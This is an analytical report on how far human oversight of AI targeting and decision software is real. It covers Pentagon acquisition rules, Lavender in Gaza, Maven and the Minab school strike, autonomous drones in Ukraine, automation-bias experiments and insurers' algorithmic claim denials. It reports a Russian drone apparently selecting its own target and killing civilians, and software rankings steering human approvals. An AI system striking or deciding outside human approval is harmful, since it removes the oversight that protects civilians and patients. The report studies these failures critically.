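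For the targeting system, only testing scored "explicit". Human oversight, data rights, cybersecurity and long-term maintenance all scored "partial". The department has plenty of general guidance on accountability and human control, but the pathway's main instruction includes no fixed way to verify that oversight is technically possible before a programme leaves planning. It requires neither an "Oversight Plan" nor a responsible AI review at that point.

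The army's buyers could write "human in the loop" in their strategy and move on to development without specifying how long the officer has for each target, whether she sees the original video, or what the program does if she doesn't respond. The flight planner needs less guidance, because its users can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather.

An oversight plan could answer those questions before the army pays for development. In 2021, Australian defence scientists proposed a similar plan for AI projects with high ethical risk. Their draft contract template would require the supplier to deliver a "Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan". Australia published the template as research, not as binding policy.

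The "explicit" score for testing also needs a caveat because the pathway's core documents contain little about testing AI. The useful detail is in separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, and Lugo and Davis warn that an office that overlooks it may test the targeting system like ordinary software. Even a thorough test of the model's accuracy would not show whether the officer notices its mistakes.

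The study examines written rules, so it can't show that any real programme lacked proper oversight. One analyst with experience in defence acquisition did all the scoring, and another might have scored some items differently. The study's list of governing documents leaves out Directive 3000.09, whose rules on controls and testing would apply if the targeting program counted as part of a weapon. The study therefore probably understates what the Pentagon requires of software built into a missile. Its finding is most persuasive for software on a separate headquarters server, which the directive probably doesn't cover.

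Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with mandatory content on human oversight. But the Pentagon created the pathway to buy software faster, and a compulsory plan could become one more form that contractors fill with stock phrases. That risk would be smaller if the plan had to include a trial result, such as the share of planted false targets that officers rejected.

### Ten projects under audit

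GAO asked each of ten parts of the department, including the army, the navy and Cyber Command, about one of its AI projects. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Eisner notes that some were weapons projects, for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| What respondents reported | Projects | What it leaves open |
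|---|---|---|
| No requirements that matched the tenets | 4 of 10 | Whether the project had a rule on human approval under another name |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment | 7 of 10; the other 3 didn't know | Whether anyone would act on a warning |
| Operational risks identified | 6 of 10 | Whether the other four had looked for any |

The first answer is the best evidence that the department has not followed its own guidance, but it doesn't prove a breach. The tenet covers only "applicable" requirements, and an office could argue that its project had none. The three respondents who didn't know about monitoring may not have been the people who would run it.

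The components did better on organisation. Nine of the ten had established, or begun to establish, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. But a committee that meets quarterly can't review each recommendation in time to stop a bad one from reaching the artillery officer.

GAO surveyed offices rather than operators, so its results can't show whether anyone skipped a required approval. They also can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. EconoTimes reported that officials thought the true number was probably higher. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the department's latest AI strategy, though GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026.

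Some obstacles were practical. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length. An Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. A buyer without that information may be able to test what a model does but would struggle to explain to operators when it is likely to fail.

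The central office also struggled to keep up. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan (45 percent) were unfinished. As of February, the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, which Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

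The department's council on responsible AI, where the services are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had struggled to learn about other components' practices while building their own oversight structure. The council had no charter setting how often it should meet, so it seems to have broken no rule by stopping.

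Since the reorganisation in August 2025, the AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let it concentrate on delivering AI and move much more quickly. Both accounts may be right, since an office can deliver more software while having fewer people to check human oversight of it.

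The department's January 2026 strategy also changed what "responsible" means for a buyer. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also made model objectivity a primary buying criterion. The provision on usage policies is aimed at suppliers' restrictions, such as Anthropic's, and doesn't cancel any duty to keep a person involved. But an official could now describe a purchase as responsible partly because the supplier had set no limits on its use.

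GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but GAO still lists them as open and has set no completion date. An earlier case suggests that agreement may not lead to quick action. In 2023, GAO recommended a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce, and the department partly agreed. It sent a plan in August 2024 but had provided nothing further as of September 2025, according to GAO.

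### Contract terms that nobody passes on

Buyers can learn from each other's good requirements only if they can find them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and analysed 44 contracts and other agreements. It found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases.

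The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned, including through an online library run by the government's central purchasing agency. Officials said they weren't ready to contribute, because their policies didn't require anyone to record lessons. The auditors warned that agencies were missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on data rights and testing. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

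The clearest examples are civilian. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide-prevention tool in 2023 because the improvement didn't justify the cost, but recorded no lessons. The federal disaster agency told a supplier that its model had trouble telling types of home apart, but kept no record of that feedback, so another office could buy from the same supplier without knowing about the problem.

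The gap described in the April review would also affect human oversight, though the review was not about that subject. If an army trial showed that officers needed thirty seconds and the original video to catch false targets, the navy could require both in its next contract. Without a record of the trial, the navy might have to repeat it or accept whatever the supplier offered.

Outsiders know even less about the Pentagon's purchases than about civilian ones. Most federal agencies must publish a list of the AI they use, but the Pentagon is exempt. GAO chose its four cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

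### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has said more about how many drones its largest projects should deliver, and how quickly, than about what an operator must do. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By most accounts, the military had received hundreds by the deadline.

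Hicks said that a human is always responsible for the use of force, and that Replicator would follow existing policy on autonomous weapons. So the programme seems to have added no public standard of its own for human control. The department has not published which Replicator weapons, if any, went through the senior review for autonomous weapons. This is not evidence that officials skipped the review, because a weapon whose operator picks every target wouldn't need one.

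The first weapon the Pentagon named for Replicator, the Switchblade 600, probably belongs in that group. It is a loitering munition that sends video to an operator, who chooses the target and can call off the attack during the final approach. The manufacturer offered this control before Replicator existed, and no published Replicator requirement would stop the Pentagon from buying a munition without it.

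Replicator also paid for software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones at once, which could change the operator's job even if the drones stayed the same. Suppose one operator supervises 200 drones that find 200 vehicles in ten minutes. If she has to approve every attack, she has three seconds for each. A required limit on how many attacks one person could approve per minute would address this, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced one.

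On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want to nominate a commander by January 7 and have the command start operating by October 1, 2027.

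The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement does not mention human judgment or control, but this has no legal effect because Directive 3000.09 applies to the whole department. Mission statements rarely list the rules a command must obey.

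The command's buying powers matter more. Its planners want acquisition authority similar to a military service's, and intend to discuss this with Congress by the end of December. Vincent reports that they think Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The command could then write requirements for large numbers of drones. Congress could grant that authority on the condition that the requirements state what each operator must approve and how many drones one operator may supervise.

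### A British missile that needed a second seeker

Britain once bought new hardware because its rules required more human control than an existing weapon allowed. The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005, was built to destroy columns of tanks and used radar to find armoured vehicles by itself after launch. In Afghanistan, British rules of engagement required a person to identify the target and keep the weapon directed at it. The original Brimstone didn't allow this, so pilots couldn't use it there.

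In 2008 the Ministry of Defence issued an urgent requirement for a version of the missile with a second, laser-guided seeker. The pilot or a soldier on the ground points a laser at one vehicle, and the missile flies to the reflected light. The manufacturer converted several hundred existing missiles.

The rule about human control had become a physical part that people could inspect and test. Testers could park two identical trucks side by side, point the laser at one, and record which truck the missile hit. No comparable trial could show whether a weapon had "context-appropriate human involvement", the phrase in Britain's 2022 policy.

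The new seeker did not guarantee human control in every attack, because the missile kept its radar and a pilot could still select a mode that didn't use the laser. The seeker let a person choose one vehicle and keep the missile on it, and the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required this. If commanders had relaxed those rules, the same missile could again have been used to find tanks on its own.

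The example is also easier than most AI purchases, because a laser spot shows exactly which target a person has chosen. An officer who approves a target on a screen may simply not have rejected it. But Britain's method could work for software too. The ministry paid for the second seeker because its forces couldn't use the missile in Afghanistan without it. An American commander could likewise refuse to use a targeting program until trials showed that officers caught its mistakes, which would give the office buying it a strong reason to put that test in the contract.

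## What did human control amount to in recent wars?

In Gaza and Iran, people approved the attacks, but software helped determine which targets they saw. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza. Drone pilots in Ukraine usually choose the target, but they can't call off the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. Most of these practices could satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop.

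| | Gaza, from 2023 | Iran, 2026 | Ukraine, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials promised | Analysts examine targets independently | Humans make the final decision on what to shoot | Apparently nothing specific about lost radio links |
| What the person did | Mainly checked that the target was a man | Approved targets that software had helped to list | Chose the target, or in some Russian drones reportedly left that to software |
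| How long it took | About 20 seconds, by one account | Nobody has published review times | The pilot's part ends when the link fails |
| Main evidence | Anonymous testimony, which the army disputes | Anonymous officials and a UN report; the Pentagon's own findings are unpublished | Pilots' accounts, intercepted video, wreckage and Ukrainian officials |

### Lavender in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Israeli army used at least two programs to recommend targets in Gaza. The Gospel listed buildings, and Lavender listed people. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have no official records to check their accounts against.

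According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad members, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Fortune (2024) reports that people with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The training data also included some civil defence workers, so the program may have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of membership.

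Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the program had listed someone or to examine the raw intelligence, according to testimony quoted in Longreads (2024). One officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to Common Dreams, an officer identified as B. described a check of "just a few seconds" and said that officers had checked more at first.

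The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent, a figure reportedly from the army's own check of several hundred names. On a list of 37,000, that would mean about 3,700 mistakes. The officers' check could have caught few of them, because confirming that a target was male did not show whether the program had wrongly linked him to Hamas. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

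The Israeli military's official account was different. It said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions and the military's own rules. It told CNN it did not use AI to identify terrorists, though it did not deny that Lavender exists, according to GZERO Media. It has also called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. An army could also say that its officers identify the targets, since an officer approves each name. But the word "independent" is hard to reconcile with the testimony, because an officer who looks only at the program's output has no independent evidence to examine. If the testimony is accurate, either officers ignored the rule or commanders relaxed it. Records of how long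 each approval took and how many names officers rejected would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

### Maven and the school in Minab

During the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised in a video that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by Newswav. He also confirmed that his forces were using AI to sift through data so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react.

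Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and lets staff plan strikes in one program. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven would probably fall outside Directive 3000.09, which excludes most decision-support software. However, a House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

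With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams could work at once and might have prepared some targets before the war.

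Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Either way, a ranked list of points of interest influences what a busy officer looks at first.

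On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, though other counts are higher. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). That finding concerns the attack itself and would not depend on whether AI had suggested the target.

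The best-supported explanation is that the military used old data. In March, officials told reporters that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that the US was responsible and that its targeting information was outdated, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The school stood on what had been part of a military base. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the label.

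At least one intelligence analyst recorded the change years before the strike, but investigators found that the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems didn't share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Officers are also supposed to check old intelligence against newer satellite imagery. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to do so, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

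AI's role is less certain. In March, former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame for giving Maven stale data. In September, Bloomberg gave a fuller account, citing people involved in the internal review. As EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* relays it, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack. Some Central Command staff had too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and the program had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

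Both accounts can be true if people failed to update a record, software turned the record into a recommendation, and other people accepted it. Neither account suggests that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. But all of this comes from anonymous sources, who disagree on some details. One person told The Washington Post that the building had been recorded as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

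Several important facts are still not public:

- who approved the school as a target, what they saw and how long they took;
- whether Maven recommended it only because of the old label or also because of other data;
- whether Claude processed any information about the site;
- whether anyone tried to remove it from the list.

The Pentagon could answer these questions by publishing its investigation. On October 13, Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. By October 23 the Pentagon had not announced a date. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

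David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision before the United States bombed the school. This was his own assessment, but nothing in the published accounts contradicts it. If he is right, the bombing was consistent with Admiral Cooper's promise.

### What reaches the approver

Suppose a program examines 10,000 sites and sends 1,000 to a team of officers, who reject 50. Forces then attack the other 950. An officer made the final decision about each attack, so a pledge like Cooper's is kept. But the program filtered out 9,000 sites before the officers saw them and selected the facts they saw about the rest. If a school is listed as a "military compound" and its file omits an analyst's note, even a careful officer may approve the attack.

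An extra hour with the same file wouldn't necessarily help that officer, who would need a newer photograph or the missing note. The Minab reports suggest a failure of this kind, while the Gaza testimony describes officers who had very little time and didn't look at the underlying intelligence. Both groups may have trusted the software too much, as laboratory studies of automation bias would predict.

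People can still control software like Lavender by setting the score above which a person becomes a target. Lowering that score from 90 to 80 might immediately add thousands of names, and a commander's choice to do so could matter more than any officer's approval of a single name. Cooper's promise doesn't cover this choice, because setting a score is not a decision to shoot a particular person.

Other staff can also stop a bad target before it reaches the approver. In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this lack of assessment to staff cuts and decisions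 about the team's role. The Pentagon could remove these checks without changing its promise about final decisions.

On September 16, witnesses at a hearing in Washington told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The host appears to have been the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can't write laws. The five witnesses included staff from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, a Carnegie Endowment scholar and a military ethicist. The commission also added +972's Lavender article and a New York Times report on a Russian drone to its record. The hearing drew more attention in Congress to the concern, but it could not establish what happened in Minab while the Pentagon's findings were secret.

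Adding large language models to Maven raised the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026). With the same number of reviewers, each target would get a fifth as much review time. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, argues that at this speed commanders still make the final decision but are losing the ability to cross-check what the system gives them.

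### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, a drone pilot's role can end before the drone strikes. Both armies jam radio signals heavily, and a drone may lose contact with its pilot just before it reaches the target. Terminal guidance software lets the drone continue without that contact. The pilot finds a target on the drone's video and locks the software onto it, and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight.

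Ukrainian forces began using AI on a large scale in 2025 to guide drones to their targets, first on small drones that pilots fly by live camera feed, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Longer-range winged drones followed in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who uses the name Mex described an attack on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," the pilot said. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, that shows a Ukrainian drone completing its attack on a locked target.

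Neither government seems to have published a promise about what its drones do when they lose contact with their pilots, although Ukraine joined the more general A Coruña declaration. A pilot who locks a drone onto a tank has chosen the target, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under American policy, with a human in the loop.

A promise to supervise the drone would be much harder to keep. A supervisor needs to see what is happening and be able to send a command, and jamming can prevent both. Suppose a pilot locks onto an army truck from a kilometre away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour will reach it in 36 seconds. If the link fails after five seconds and an ambulance then stops beside the truck, the pilot won't see it and couldn't divert the drone anyway.

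The enemy decides when to jam, so it has some control over whether the promise holds. The promise also fails in exactly the situation the army bought the software for. An approval the pilot gave before losing contact still counts, but the pilot couldn't have taken the ambulance into account when giving it.

An army could make the promise easier to keep. It could connect pilots to drones by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, although Euromaidan Press suggests that terminal guidance may be cheaper. It could also program drones to abandon an attack when they lose contact, but then the enemy could stop every attack with a jammer. The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 set a more practical rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. If they lost contact, they were not allowed to select and attack targets that no operator had chosen. Such a rule still allows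 terminal guidance to a target the operator has already chosen.

Some Russian drones appear to go beyond that limit. Analysts who examined crashed V2U drones concluded they can fly for up to an hour and strike without human intervention, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. On July 6, 2026, a different model, a small winged Molniya, killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. It seems to have been heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall. Ukrainian officials believe they can prove Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

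Investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage with unencrypted object-recognition software, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Such code can show what kinds of object a drone could recognise, but it is weaker evidence of what the operators did that day, such as whether they picked out the petrol station before the launch. The public depends on Ukrainian officials for that information. They represent one side in the war, though they examined wreckage from several attacks.

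The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports three deaths. If the Ukrainian account is right, nobody approved the final target in that attack. Russia would not necessarily have broken a promise, because it has never accepted a rule that a person must approve each target.

### Could the software reduce civilian harm?

Military supporters of these systems argue that people without AI make mistakes too. Joseph Votel, a retired general, favours using AI in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. In the same article, David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the steps leading to an attack from AI that controls them.

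The Minab strike gives this argument some support. People working with unconnected databases had years to correct the record and didn't. A program could have compared old and new satellite images of every site on the list and flagged the school's new walls and entrance. It could also have searched other databases for the analyst's note. The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close gaps like these.

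Terminal guidance can also prevent some accidents. A drone that loses contact with its pilot over a town may crash into a random house, whereas one locked onto a target should continue towards the vehicle the pilot chose. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that some experts even argue that weapons that choose their own targets can be safer, though the Red Cross strongly opposes using them without human involvement.

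These benefits are plausible, but armies have published little evidence of them. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told a parliamentary committee that improvements in accuracy or reductions in unintended harm had "not yet been demonstrated", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Chapa (2026), the ethicist at the Lantos hearing, has written a book on military AI. He thinks AI could reduce the confusion of war if armies use it wisely, but could make them overconfident if they don't.

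Deptula's distinction is useful for a drone that picks its own target, but less useful for Maven, which can support a decision while still determining most of what the decision-maker knows. Whether such software reduces harm probably depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. A ten-minute check of recent images for each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts.

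## Can the person in the loop do what the pledges assume?

Often they can't. Pledges to keep a human in the loop assume that a person who is allowed to reject a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. In experiments, people miss many of the machine's errors and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. They seem to do better when they know the subject well, judge the case themselves first and can see the underlying evidence, but few pledges promise any of these conditions.

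### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. Rules on solely automated decisions encourage rubber-stamping, and officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Policies on "meaningful"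 input usually call for the overseer to understand the algorithm, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green also argued that these policies shift blame. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The people who chose the system could blame an officer for not catching its mistake.

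The task itself is part of the problem. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one.

Green drew on other researchers' experiments as well as his own, and noted at least one exception, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence shows that people are unreliable overseers, though they do catch some errors.

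### How much does the human add?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI alone. That loss was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. It was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a claim. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but that could be due to chance.

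The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people beat the AI, the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations over the better of the two. When the AI beat people, the combination lost 0.54. One team of researchers got both results from the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
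| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. This is a problem for the pledges, because organisations tend to adopt software they think outperforms their staff. As the software improves, the person who approves its output becomes more likely to make the results worse.

But average accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. An officer who makes more small mistakes than the machine but stops one strike on a school may still be worth having. We can't tell from the meta-analysis, because it compares average performance on whatever each experiment measured.

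The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the two analyses used almost entirely different studies, which makes the shared pattern more convincing.

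### What happens when the machine is wrong?

People working with a machine can do better than people working alone simply by following its advice, if it is usually right. Researchers have to plant errors in the machine's output to find out whether people catch them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 weapons directive, and Samotin works at West Point.

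In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the source had "undergone extensive testing", so they seem to have considered how much to trust the advice.

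This is among the best evidence that military training can help, although the public sample took the test three years earlier and the cadets were better at the task from the start. The task was also easier than most oversight. Cadets answered before seeing any advice, whereas an officer who works through a target list starts with the software's answer. The experiment didn't test whether cadets would notice something the algorithm had failed to flag, such as a hostile aircraft.

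Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference. That figure is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include trials in which people's first answer already matched the algorithm's and they had no reason to switch.

People do much worse at noticing discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates in four minutes, and analysed 1,526 choices. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without AI advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the software recommended only the white candidates for well-paid jobs, people favoured white candidates 90 percent of the time. When it recommended only the non-white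 candidates, people favoured them about as often. With a milder bias modelled on real systems, people favoured white candidates for the same jobs 75 percent of the time, almost exactly the software's rate. Even people who rated the advice as poor were often swayed by it.

The participants weren't professional recruiters. Because the candidates were equally good, no single choice was clearly a mistake, and the discrimination shows up only across many choices. Even a careful manager can't see it if she approves one shortlist at a time, but someone who reviews a month of shortlists could.

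Professionals did no better in a study for the European Commission. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and found them equally likely to follow a discriminatory AI and one designed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Commission, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove it. So in this experiment, the human check didn't make up for the discriminatory AI.

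Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Half were offered sound advice on every case, and the rest were offered advice with serious errors planted in three cases. The doctors offered flawed advice scored 73 percent on average and the others 85 percent, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. But the doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, and many evidently didn't spot its mistakes.

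Experts who change their judgment after seeing AI advice may not improve it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

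### Health insurers and the 1.2-second review

Human approval can become cursory when there are many cases to review. The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, which checks whether the procedure on a bill matches the patient's diagnosis. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents obtained by the news organisation ProPublica.

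Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. They argue that its policies promise a medical director will decide whether care was medically necessary, but that the directors "are not involved in reviewing patients' claims", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. It also said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment.

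Cigna's defence has some merit. If a plan never covers a particular test for a given diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file may add little. The 1.2-second average could come from doctors approving large batches at once rather than glancing at each claim. But in that case the software makes the decision and the doctor at most approves the rule behind it, which is not what the plaintiffs say the policies promised.

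No court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 removed one plaintiff from the California case, leaving two who hope to represent a larger class. Another *Joint Stipulation*, dated August 24, shows that the parties were still gathering evidence. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify only once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. Those documents and depositions could show what the doctors looked at.

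The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is more about whether reviewers were free to disagree with an algorithm than about how fast they worked. Families of patients sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, which is used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. They allege that the company used it to cut off care that doctors had recommended, and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. UnitedHealth has said the tool only helps plan care, and that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the patient's plan.

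*Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports a claim by the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. Social media posts have presented this figure as the algorithm's error rate, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate for all denials could be much lower. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the lawsuit has survived a major challenge. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict.

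Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers in Gaza had only seconds to assess each target were probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation.

### A reviewer with 300 cases a day

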